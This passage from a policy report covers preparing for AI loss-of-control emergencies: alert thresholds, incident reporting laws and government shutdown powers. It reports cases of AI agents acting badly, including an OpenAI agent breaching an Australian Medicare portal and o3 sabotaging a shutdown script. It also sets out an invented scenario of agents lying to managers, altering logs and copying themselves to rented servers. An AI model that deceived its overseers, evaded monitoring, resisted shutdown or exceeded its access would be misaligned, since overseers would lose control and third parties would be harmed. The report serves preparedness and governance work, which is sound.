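| Alert | Safety has declined substantially, or could | The plant also staffs its technical support centre, and outside agencies stand by |
| Site area emergency | Systems that protect the public have failed or probably will | All emergency centres open and teams measure radiation |
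| General emergency | Core damage has begun or is imminent, and containment may fail | The plant recommends that people nearby evacuate or take shelter |

Operators choose the class by checking instrument readings and plant conditions against a prepared list. Under the industry's standard list, losing all outside electricity for 15 minutes is an unusual event. Losing both outside electricity and the plant's own generators for 15 minutes is a site area emergency. If the operators probably cannot restore power before the core overheats, it becomes a general emergency.

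Once the readings are available, the plant has 15 minutes to declare the emergency class and another 15 to notify state and local authorities. The supervisor on shift can declare without asking the company's executives. Engineers worked out years earlier what each reading implies, so nobody in the control room has to estimate the probability of a meltdown.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

The International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories set up on a United Nations recommendation, issues a notice when an object more than 10 metres across has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth.

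In December 2024, a telescope in Chile spotted the asteroid 2024 YR4, roughly 40 to 90 metres across. By late January 2025 the estimated chance of it hitting Earth in December 2032 had passed 1%, and the network issued its notice on 29 January. The estimate peaked at 3.1% on 18 February and fell to a few thousandths of 1% within a week.

This rise and fall is normal. Early observations place the asteroid somewhere along a long strip of space, and the chance of impact is roughly the share of the strip that Earth covers. In a simplified example, Earth is 12,700 kilometres across and the strip is 1.27 million kilometres long, so the chance is 1%. Better observations shorten the strip to 420,000 kilometres. If Earth is still inside it, the chance rises to 3%. Further observations then shorten the strip until Earth is outside it, and the chance drops almost to zero.

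The network was therefore right to issue the notice when it did, even though no impact will follow. Using a 1% threshold to evacuate a city would have been a mistake, but the notice caused little disruption because it mainly led astronomers to make more observations and space agencies to start discussing their options.

### Why AI has no equivalent measurement

Somani and colleagues found no consensus on the best warning signs of loss of control and no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Senior officials in RAND's European exercises had the same problem when they debated whether they faced a national crisis.

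Astronomers can use an asteroid's position to estimate its chance of hitting Earth because they know the laws of motion. A developer can measure how well a model hacks, but has no accepted theory for converting that score into a yearly chance of loss of control. Models may also behave differently in tests than in use, whereas observing an asteroid does not change its course. Nobody has a long record of AI near misses from which to estimate the odds.

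AI planners can borrow more from the nuclear classes, which depend on the state of one plant. For an AI agent, the equivalent readings might be:

- it has reached a network that its task does not allow
- it has used a password or key that no person gave it
- it is still running ten minutes after a stop command
- a copy of the model is on a computer that the developer does not recognise

An engineer can check each of these without judging the agent's intent. The checks would not catch a system that stayed within its permissions while misleading the people who relied on it. They also require someone to be watching, and nobody was during the AI Security Institute's tests.

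Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes setting incident triggers separately for each model. Before release, the developer would have to write a "national security case", a structured, evidence-based argument that the model does not pose unacceptable risks. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident. The developer would have to report it within 24 hours to a government agency, which could coordinate containment.

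Suppose the case claims that a model's agents cannot get past the filters on their internet access. If one agent does get past them, that is an incident, even if it causes no harm. Much as in the nuclear approach, the developer decides what an observation would mean before anyone makes it. However, the developer also drafts the claims, and a vaguely worded claim is hard to weaken. Ortega's proposal covers only models already released to the public, and the Hugging Face agents were running in an internal test. He notes that a similar document could cover models in internal use.

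### Seven indicators and a scale of levels

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, borrow a method from intelligence agencies. Analysts list the behaviours that would precede a threat, called indicators, and then look for documented cases, called indications. They propose seven indicators:

- **scheming:** pursuing other goals in secret while appearing to comply
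- **manipulation:** exploiting vulnerable users, or coordinating with other AI systems to get around human control
- **deception:** creating false beliefs by misstating or leaving out facts
- **self-preserving behaviour:** avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement
- **unauthorised resource acquisition:** obtaining access, permissions or human help beyond what the system may use
- **goal misgeneralisation:** competently pursuing a goal that fitted the training but not the new situation
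- **drift:** gradually losing desired behaviour over time in use

Unauthorised resource acquisition is fairly easy to observe, but identifying scheming requires a judgement about the system's goals, which investigators may still be disputing months later. The documented cases also vary widely in how strongly they suggest a loss of control. In one set of experiments by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 trials, although clearer instructions reduced such behaviour in later tests. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also count security flaws in AI-written code as goal misgeneralisation. One analysis found such flaws in about 12% of 7,700 files, but human programmers write insecure code too, so the flaws are weak evidence of a loss of control.

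The indicators feed into a scale:

| Level | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications anywhere |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies pointing to the same indicator |
| 3 | A consistent pattern across different uses, or two indicators together |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three indicators in one case, concealment or measurable harm |
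| 5 | Control fundamentally compromised, corrective measures ineffective and harm at scale |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level, but they report that each of the seven indicators has appeared in experiments, academic research or real use. This suggests at least Level 2 under their own conditions.

The scale was meant to describe the general state of risk, like a national terrorism threat level, so it is hard to apply to a single event. The Hugging Face intrusion began in a controlled test, which suggests Level 1, but it did measurable harm to an outside company, which suggests Level 4. Many of the conditions are joined by "and/or", so two officials could defend different levels for the same event.

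### An invented incident hour by hour

Several freight companies use agents from one developer to book lorries and pay invoices. The levels below follow the published conditions, but the actions are invented because the scale does not include any.

| Hour | What responders learn | Level | Action a plan could attach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One agent has opened a cloud account without permission | 2 | The customer saves the logs and calls the developer |
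| 3 | A second customer finds the same thing, and its agent falsely told a manager that the account was approved | 3 | The developer checks its other customers and calls the government's duty officer |
| 7 | Agents have altered logs and restarted after a stop command; $2 million has gone to the wrong accounts | 4 | Officials meet within an hour to consider a declaration |
| 12 | The developer withdraws access, and most agents stop, but some copies continue on rented machines | 4 | Officials warn cloud companies and ports |
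| 20 | The copies disrupt freight at several major ports, and every attempt to stop them has failed | 5 | Ministers take over the main decisions |
| 30 | A cloud company closes the account paying for the machines, and activity stops | Unclear | Officials check for other copies before standing down |

The timeline starts when somebody notices the account, which may be days after the agent opened it. By hour 7 the event is already at Level 4. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, warning that such systems may be widely used by the time an event reaches that level and that AI systems act faster than people can respond.

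The second customer's report is enough for Level 3 because its agent shows two indicators together, unauthorised resource acquisition and deception. But noticing that the problem has spread depends on one developer seeing both customers' reports. If the freight companies had bought agents from different developers, neither developer would have known about the other's case. The scale also has no condition for moving back down, which becomes a problem for the officials at hour 30. A nuclear plant's plan includes criteria for ending an emergency, and an AI plan would need them too, such as a full day without activity and a completed search of the developer's records.

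### Criteria for escalating across borders

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response. They belong to the same Arcadia Impact taskforce that produced the capability-planning method. An assessor works through these questions in order:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Does an existing rule exclude it, as some do for military systems?
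3. Did a model help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did someone take a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or did the developer lose control?
4. Does it share a cause with earlier incidents, so that assessors should judge them together?
5. How severe is the harm, on a scale of five?
6. Does containing it require other countries?
7. Will permanent damage in one country affect others?
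8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

The result is "escalate", "alert" or "discard". A yes to the third question means escalation even if nobody has been harmed. Gomez and colleagues took this idea from the World Health Organization's rules, which require countries to report any case of smallpox without waiting for an outbreak.

When applied to ten cases, the criteria gave five results of "escalate", two of "alert" and three of "discard". The one case classed as loss of control, in which a coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work, was rated only "alert". Nobody had identified the agent's operator or its underlying model, so an assessor could hardly say whether a developer had lost control. The trial shows how the questions work, but ten cases judged by the team that wrote the criteria cannot give a reliable error rate.

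The opening question, whether AI is involved, could lead an assessor to dismiss a real loss-of-control event. At Hugging Face, nobody knew for nine days that the intruders were AI agents from OpenAI, so an assessor who required proof of AI involvement would have set the case aside. Gomez and colleagues allow for different degrees of confidence, so a plan could treat "possible" as "yes" until someone rules AI out.

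They also consider harms with no clear start, such as the effects of chatbots on vulnerable users. For these they suggest copying banks, which expect some fraud and raise the alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. The same approach could suit passive loss of control. For example, a government could track how often staff overrule an automated benefits system and investigate if the rate suddenly halves.

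### Who must report what

| Duty | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if people are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | January 2027 |
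| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National market surveillance authorities | Usually 15 days, with shorter limits for deaths and critical infrastructure | August 2026 on paper; see below |

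The definitions of a reportable incident matter more than the deadlines. Under California's SB 53, loss of control is reportable if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm is reportable if it results from a "catastrophic risk", which has a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. Gomez and colleagues found only one category that requires no confirmed harm, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Even then, the deception must show a materially greater catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke it. New York's lawmakers amended the RAISE Act in 2026 to bring its wording close to California's.

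The EU's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. Gomez and colleagues note that these categories also mostly require harm that has already occurred. EU financial firms, by contrast, have graduated thresholds for computer failures, such as 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption or two affected member states.

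The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, changed several dates in the AI Act but did not postpone the obligations in the chapter on general-purpose models, which includes Article 55. Those obligations have applied since 2 August 2025, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* confirms, so summaries that call the Act "delayed" can mislead. The Omnibus's new wording for Article 56 directs the Commission to keep checking whether codes of practice cover the obligations in Article 55.

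The reporting duty in Article 73 belongs to a chapter that was due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of a different chapter, Chapter III, until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Section 1 contains the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. Until those rules apply, no system is legally high-risk, so the duty in Article 73 covers no systems. No court has tested this reading, but it follows from how the articles fit together.

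Article 55 of the AI Act contains the EU reporting duty that currently applies to loss of control. The EU's voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for these reports, including two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as a model copying its own weights out of the developer's systems. The deadlines run from when the developer learns that its model was involved. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it is debatable whether the duty covers incidents in internal tests.

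### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal agent to research public medical spending in Australia. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. After failing to get non-public data from one agency, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It found a way to make the server carry out instructions, read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence of access to patient records.

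Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government released in November, to reconstruct what followed. Dates are in Australian time.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI records the incident during a review of old runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
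| 11 September | Staff read the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw, tell the national cyber agency and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The offices of the prime minister and other ministers learn of it, as does Australia's AI Safety Institute |

The news took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI did not notice the event for about the first 54 days, then knew for about 29 days without telling Australia. The government took another nine days to pass the message upwards.

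A reporting law could have shortened only the middle period. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 12 August, the deadlines would have been as follows.

| Deadline | Report due | Days saved | Would it have covered the case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ortega's proposal, 24 hours | 13 August | 28 | Only if extended to internal models |
| New York, 72 hours | 15 August | 26 | No, the law was not yet in force |
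| EU code, 5 days | 17 August | 24 | Doubtful, given an internal agent and little harm |
| California, 15 days | 27 August | 14 | Probably not, since nobody was hurt |

None of these reports would have gone to Canberra either. California's would have gone to the state's emergency office, and the EU's to Brussels. To help here, a law would need to cover unauthorised access even when no one is injured, and require the developer to tell the victim or the victim's government directly.

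It would also need to accept incomplete reports. OpenAI wanted to finish its investigation before giving agencies a detailed account, but has since said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which quotes the company's statement. An initial report could give only the time, the affected system and a telephone number.

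For the first 54 days, the problem was detection. OpenAI found the incident only when it reviewed "billions" of earlier runs, and the Australian systems had also missed it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

Australian officials could have saved several days without any new law. Services Australia runs a cyber centre around the clock, but OpenAI's email went to an inbox for tips from the public. Staff then rated the incident "low" in impact, which was reasonable for an intrusion that exposed no patient data, but the rating took no account of the cause. On 19 September, someone in the minister's office asked by text message whether the agency had involved the AI Safety Institute, which it had not. A trigger for any unauthorised access by an AI agent, whatever the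 damage, would have put a call to the institute on the first day's checklist.

### False alarms and late ones

Such a broad trigger would produce many false alarms. Suppose a developer monitors a million agent runs, of which ten are dangerous. Its monitor catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless runs. Staff would receive about 1,009 alerts, of which fewer than 1% would be real. If they shut down a data centre after each alert, about 1,000 of the shutdowns would be unnecessary, and these would do far more damage than the agents.

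A second, independent check with the same accuracy would leave about nine alerts, eight of them real. However, two of the ten dangerous runs would now go undetected, and the benefit would disappear if both checks relied on the same log and an agent had altered it. The first alert should therefore trigger a step that causes little disruption, such as a review by a person, while disruptive actions wait for confirmation.

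How long officials can spend checking depends on how fast the problem grows. If an escaped model doubled its copies every six hours, there would be about 26% more copies to find after a two-hour check, and 16 times as many after a 24-hour check. A plan could set a time limit on each check and let the next action go ahead if nobody has an answer by then.

False alarms also do less harm if officials can withdraw them quickly. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly sent a phone alert telling residents that a ballistic missile was on its way. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to phones, partly because nobody had prepared one. Officials planning for AI emergencies could draft the cancellation along with the warning.

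Developers will report fewer doubtful cases if each report leads to a fine or hostile news coverage. Aviation investigators examine near misses under a no-blame principle. Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI rule that requires companies to report near misses. A rule that protects prompt reports need not protect companies that conceal problems or ignore the same fault twice.

### Monitoring from outside the developers

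Gomez and colleagues note that developers usually see a hazard first and have the least incentive to report it. Somani and colleagues recommend disclosure channels and protection for employees who come forward. Outsiders can also look for evidence themselves.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs a Loss of Control Observatory that searches for public posts in which users show AI systems deceiving them or ignoring their instructions. In March 2026 it reported nearly 700 such cases over about six months, with a roughly fivefold rise during that period.

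The rise is a reason to investigate further, but it is weak evidence of how much the systems had changed. More people were using agents, and people post examples of strange behaviour more often when the subject is in the news. Some screenshots may be incomplete or faked. The number of cases per agent task would be a better measure, but only the developers know how many tasks there were.

The observatory also could not have found the Medicare intrusion, because the agent was internal and had no user to post about it. The traces were in the portal's server logs and in OpenAI's records. Governments could search their own logs for similar activity, and cloud companies could report machines that run agents for customers they cannot identify. If analysts saw the same pattern at three agencies on a Saturday, they would need a number to call, and the person who answered would need to know which minister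 to alert.

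## Who would be in charge, and under what legal powers

The minister who receives that Saturday call has to know whether her department is responsible and what she may order other people to do. A contingency plan should settle both beforehand. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted such a plan but, according to Smith and colleagues, thought the United States had neither done the thinking it required nor built the means to carry it out.

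An invented case makes the gaps easier to see. A model made by an American developer has copied itself out of the developer's systems. One copy runs on a server in Virginia, rented from an American cloud company, and another runs on a server in Manchester, rented from a British one. Both servers are rented in the names of firms that do not exist. The developer cannot access either server. Nobody has been hurt so far.

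### The parts of a plan

| Part | What it settles | Possible British entry for this case |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | What planners expect to be true, including what may not work | The developer can recognise its model but cannot stop the copies, and there may be more than two |
| Lead body | Who coordinates, and who takes over if the event grows | The science department, then COBR if essential services are at risk |
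| Tasks | Who does what, and in which order | The cloud company disconnects the server and keeps its disks; the developer helps to search for other copies |
| Powers | The law behind each order, and who may sign it | A request first, then an order from a named minister if the company has not agreed within an hour |
| Resources | People, money and equipment | Two engineers on call who have practised examining a seized model |
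| Communications | Who tells whom, and over which channels | Telephone numbers on paper, because the copies may be reading email |
| Stand-down | What evidence ends the response, and who decides | A week without activity and a finished search of the cloud company's records |

The lead body and the legal powers are the hardest parts of a plan to fill in, because knowledge, control and authority are split between organizations. The developer understands the model, the cloud company controls the hardware it runs on, and the police can apply for a warrant. The department coordinating the response may have no authority over any of them.

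The first step needs no emergency law, because a cloud company's terms of service normally allow it to close an account opened under a false name. Companies also did the containment themselves at Hugging Face. If the American company also owned the Manchester server, its head office could switch off both copies after one phone call.

Legal powers matter if the company refuses the request. The night manager may not believe the caller, or may fear that a real customer will sue. If an escaped model has been paying on time, the company might also want proof before giving up the income.

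### The United States

The National Cyber Incident Response Plan is the closest existing plan for the copy in Virginia. It implements a 2016 presidential directive that divides the work among agencies. The FBI investigates, CISA helps victims protect and restore their systems, and the office of the Director of National Intelligence supplies intelligence. In a serious incident they can form a joint coordination group, as they did in 2020 after hackers spread malicious code through software made by SolarWinds. Coordinating a response does not give any of these agencies power over a private company.

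The directive defines a cyber incident as an event that endangers computers, networks or the information on them. A copy that has rented a server and attacked nobody might not meet that definition, although its escape from the developer's systems probably would. Officials first published the plan in 2016 and did not substantively revise it for eight years, according to *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Officials released a draft update for comment in late 2024 but had not adopted it by November 2025.

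Most of the statutes in the table below come from the same report. The wartime communications power and the search warrant are additions.

| Power | What it allows | Would it stop the copy in Virginia? |
|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act | The president declares an emergency and can then use more than 130 other legal authorities | Not by itself, because it contains no powers of its own |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | The president restricts dealings with foreign parties after declaring an emergency that comes largely from abroad | Doubtful, since the developer and the cloud company are both American |
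| Defense Production Act, section 705 | The president demands information from industry for national defence | No, but it could help find the copy |
| CISA emergency directives | CISA orders federal civilian agencies to act within hours or days | Only if the server runs a system for one of those agencies |
| Communications Act, section 706 | After proclaiming a state or threat of war, the president can close facilities for wire communication | Perhaps, but nobody has tested it on a data centre |
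| Search warrant | A judge lets the FBI seize or remotely search a computer | Probably, if there is evidence of a crime |

The foreign-origin rule is a serious limit because presidents have relied mainly on the economic powers act in 65 of the 71 emergencies they have declared since 1976. The copy in Manchester is abroad, but a court might reasonably conclude that the danger came from the American developer. The main authorities in the Defense Production Act expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress had not renewed them a month later, so a plan that relies on them should name a fallback.

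CISA can act quickly within its narrow powers. In 2024 it issued a directive giving federal civilian agencies two days to disconnect a remote-access product after its maker disclosed a critical flaw. Private companies often follow such directives voluntarily, but the cloud company in Virginia would be free to ignore one outside its government work.

A warrant is probably the most practical route for a single server. The FBI set a precedent in April 2021, when it obtained court permission to remove hackers' malicious code from hundreds of American computers without asking the owners. But in that case people had committed a crime. American hacking law applies to a person who acts knowingly or intentionally, and an AI agent is not a person. If the copy had paid for the server with a stolen credit card, investigators could look into an ordinary fraud. If it had paid with money it earned from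 online work, evidence of a crime would have to come from the escape itself, which perhaps nobody intended.

The president could also claim that the Constitution lets him act without a statute. President Truman tried this in 1952, when he seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months. A court might be more lenient about one server than about a whole industry, but a cloud company's lawyers would cite the case, and the dispute could use up the time the order was meant to save.

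The think tank CNAS (2025) proposes building this capacity before an emergency. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small technical body within the Commerce Department, would become the lead agency for AI risks. A working group under the National Security Council and the White House science office would coordinate the other agencies. The group would meet regularly, like the existing Cyber Response Group, and write "policy playbooks" that list the powers available for each kind of AI risk.

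The division of labour is sensible, because evaluating a model and coordinating the FBI require different skills. But CAISI would need more staff. It received $10–20 million in the 2025 financial year, and CNAS recommends $59.2 million a year. CNAS also notes that CAISI's highest-paid evaluation post was budgeted at $164,000 a year, while a similar job at OpenAI paid between $200,000 and $370,000 plus shares. CAISI can still recruit people who want to work in public service, but with lower pay it may struggle to keep enough of them to cover night shifts.

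In June 2026 President Trump instead signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists the tasks the order set, which include creating a framework for companies to disclose their models to the government. Because the framework is voluntary, officials might learn more about the escaped model through it, but it would not give them the power to stop the model.

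On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on advanced AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. According to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), the force will review how agencies learn of AI-related breaches and other failures, and will recommend ways to improve the response, including under the government's existing powers.

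The force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's role. The review of notifications could be useful because a warning sent to the wrong inbox can be delayed for days, as Australia found in the Medicare case. The review of existing powers could produce the list that CNAS asked for.

Trump's announcement describes coordination and mentions no authority to give orders to companies. None of the four leaders comes from the FBI or CISA, which would do much of the work under the 2016 directive. If somebody found the copy in Virginia before the force reported, an official could reasonably call the FBI, CISA or Clayton's staff, and each might assume that another was in charge. The White House could clarify who leads in a one-page instruction, without waiting for the full report.

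Terminology is a smaller complication. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* reports that a September order tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications. The order does not change the wording of statutes, so American plans may need both terms. British officials reading an urgent American message would need to know that "Super Intelligence" can refer to any AI system.

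### The United Kingdom

Under the UK government's lead-department system, the science department is the obvious lead for the copy in Manchester, because its AI risk register includes loss of control. But listing the risk does not give the department the rota, contact list or authority it would need to lead at night.

The National Cyber Security Centre has more practice at handling incidents. According to POST, Parliament's science and technology office, the centre's 2025 annual review counted 429 incidents and classed 204 of them, about four a week, as nationally significant. The centre could help find the server and advise the company, but it has no general power to switch the server off. The AI Security Institute knows more about models but is a research body. COBR would manage the crisis if it grew. A ministerial committee on resilience, chaired by the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster,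 oversees longer-term preparation instead.

The broadest emergency powers are in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets the government make temporary regulations that can take property, ban activities and override other laws. The monarch usually approves these regulations by order, but a senior minister can make them alone if that would cause serious delay. The act defines an emergency as an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. Damage to welfare includes deaths and the disruption of money, food, energy or communications.

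One copy running quietly in Manchester would probably not meet that test, but evidence that it was preparing to attack a power grid probably would, because the act also covers imminent emergencies. The minister would have to be satisfied that the need was urgent and that existing law might be too slow or too weak. Unless officials already had draft regulations, lawyers would have to write them that night.

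British governments have never used these powers, even for Covid-19. The maximum prison sentence for disobeying the regulations is three months, which might not deter the directors of a large foreign company. The regulations also apply only in Britain, so a minister could order the disconnection in Manchester but not the one in Virginia. Nor can a government use the powers before an emergency to make a developer explain how its shutdown procedure works.

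The Centre for Long-Term Resilience concluded in September 2025 that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis" (Gevao, *Preparing for AI Emergencies*). It recommended new powers to obtain information from AI companies, direct their actions and, if necessary, restrict access to their models. Companies would also have to report serious incidents and take part in regular tests of the national response.

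The conclusion is too strong if taken literally, because emergency regulations could probably compel a British data centre to act once the danger was serious enough. But it fairly describes what officials could do in the first few hours or against a developer abroad. Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the centre's report, told TIME that officials might pull levers and find them "not really attached to anything". A simple exercise could test his claim by giving government lawyers the Manchester case at six in the evening and asking them for a signed, enforceable order by midnight.

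The report contains 34 proposals for an AI bill that was already overdue. Shaffer Shane assumes that companies will deploy more dangerous models more widely than one would like, so the government should prepare for the consequences. The campaign group ControlAI wants to prevent the danger instead. Its *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would prohibit the development of superintelligent AI and create powers to monitor and control it. UnHerd (2026) reported that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill in September. Bills from backbench MPs seldom become law without government support. Even with a successful ban, ministers would still need a way to deal with a system built illegally or abroad.

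Two other pieces of legislation may matter sooner. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which had reached report stage in the House of Commons in May 2026, would bring large data centres under cybersecurity regulation and let ministers direct regulated companies on national security grounds. The bill could cover the building in Manchester, though it was not written for AI developers. The Cabinet Office has asked for public views before a review of the Civil Contingencies Act. The review could consider whether an AI system that has escaped but not yet done damage should count as an emergency, and who would have to prove the threat.

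### China and the European Union

Suppose the second server were in Shanghai. China's Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, ranks emergencies by severity. Local governments manage the less serious ones, and the State Council, the national cabinet, leads the response to the most serious. During incidents that threaten public order, officials can take control of equipment, facilities and electricity supplies within an area. A separate cybersecurity law lets them restrict an area's network traffic if the State Council approves. An order to cut off one server would therefore face fewer legal obstacles than in the United States or Britain.

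In February 2025 China's government released a new National Emergency Response Plan that lists "artificial intelligence security" incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) treats this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering AI disasters that kill dozens of people or more. The list shows that officials regard AI incidents as possible emergencies, which goes further than the British risk register. But it is weak evidence about loss of control, because "AI security" could equally refer to misuse or ordinary failures. Nor does the listing establish which ministry would lead the response.

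In the European Union, the national government would normally lead, because member states keep responsibility for their own security. If the second server were in Frankfurt, German authorities would have to order its disconnection, while a European network of cyber agencies shared information. The European Commission, which supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it for refusing. These powers might stop the developer from offering the model in Europe, but they would not stop the copy in Frankfurt, because nobody is selling it.

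*The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the EU's AI Act has no coherent framework for coordinating a response across borders. That is broadly right, although governments could use the EU's general arrangements for cyber and political crises. Nobody has publicly tested whether those arrangements would work for an AI system that moved to another member state every few hours.

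### The dispute over new powers

The argument for new powers is mainly about speed. American agencies often need two or three years to make an ordinary rule. They can move faster for "good cause", but only within powers that Congress has already given them. Legislatures can also act quickly. Congress negotiated and passed its main Covid-19 relief law in just over a week in March 2020, and Britain's Coronavirus Act became law six days after ministers introduced it.

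Six days is fast for a parliament to pass a law, but very slow when an AI is copying itself. If the number of copies doubled every six hours, as in the earlier example, one copy would become 256 in two days. Governments therefore need either existing legal powers or a bill drafted in advance, like the one British officials had before Covid-19.

Legal certainty also helps the people who receive an order. A night manager can act at once if she knows that the caller may lawfully demand a disconnection and that her company will not be liable for obeying. If the law is unclear, a careful company will call its lawyers first, even when it wants to help.

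Opponents worry that a government would use such a power for other purposes. After deadly riots in Xinjiang in July 2009, the Chinese authorities cut off most of the region's internet access for about ten months. An order issued in response to one dangerous event can silence millions of people who had nothing to do with it. A power to disconnect AI systems could also disrupt much of daily life, because many people now use them to write, search and organise.

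Democratic governments have also stretched security powers. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers report on their most capable models, and critics objected that Congress had written the act for defence needs, not peacetime regulation. In January 2025 President Trump cancelled the order that imposed the requirement. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" when the company refused to let it use Claude models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon kept using the models while it struggled to find a replacement, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). Whoever was right about the restrictions, a developer could reasonably fear that officials would use an emergency shutdown power as a threat in a contract dispute.

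Tech Policy Press quotes Senator Bernie Sanders as saying that the June executive order "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, warned instead that such open-ended orders could give officials more ways to control how companies develop algorithms. Both complaints can be valid, because the order gives the government little it could enforce in an emergency and leaves companies unsure what officials will ask of them next.

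Much of the dispute over a new law depends on what a government would do without one. Ministers facing a dangerous system seem more likely to use the nearest available statute and argue about it afterwards than to accept that they had no power to act. A narrow law written for this purpose would then be safer than a broad one written for wars or sanctions. The opponents' case would be strong if ministers would otherwise not act, because a new law would then expand the state's power. The narrow law is safer only if ministers use it instead of stretching other laws, and Parliament or Congress would have to write that requirement into it.

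### Safeguards

Existing laws already contain most of the safeguards that a shutdown power would need, and their record shows where each can fail.

| Safeguard | Existing or proposed example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic expiry | British emergency regulations lapse after 30 days | Ministers can make new ones |
| A vote soon afterwards | The same regulations lapse unless both Houses approve them within seven days | Members vote while little evidence is available |
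| Least intrusive means | CISA must limit the intrusiveness and duration of its directives | The agency that wants the directive also judges what is necessary |
| Approval by a judge | An American search warrant | The judge depends on the agency's technical evidence |
| Regular reports | CNAS proposes that the interagency working group report to Congress every quarter | They arrive too late to stop a single order |

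An expiry date limits emergency powers only if renewing them takes some effort. Under the US National Emergencies Act, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 for more than four decades. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto that decision.

Strict safeguards can also lead ministers to use other laws. Britain imposed its Covid-19 lockdowns mainly under public health legislation, which has weaker controls than the Civil Contingencies Act. Ministers made the first lockdown rules for England on 26 March 2020, and the House of Commons did not vote on them until 4 May. Under the Civil Contingencies Act, the rules would have lapsed after seven days without a vote. People who design a new power therefore have to consider which other laws ministers could use, because the government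 may otherwise choose the one with the weakest controls.

For the Manchester case, a narrow power might work as follows. The details are invented.

1. A named minister signs an order that identifies the server or account, gives the reason and requires the company to disconnect it and preserve the data.
2. The company complies at once and is not liable to its customers for doing so. The government compensates customers who lose money through no fault of their own.
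3. A judge with a technical adviser from outside the government reviews the evidence within 24 hours and can cancel the order.
4. The order ends after 72 hours unless the judge extends it on new evidence.
5. The minister tells a parliamentary committee within a week and publishes the order within six months, with any sensitive details removed.

The order applies to one server, so a minister could not use it to switch off a chatbot that had embarrassed the government. That limit would also make the order slow to stop hundreds of copies, since the minister would have to identify each machine. Parliament could allow an order to cover every copy of a named model on a company's machines, but the reviewing judge would have to ask how many lawful customers were using the same model.

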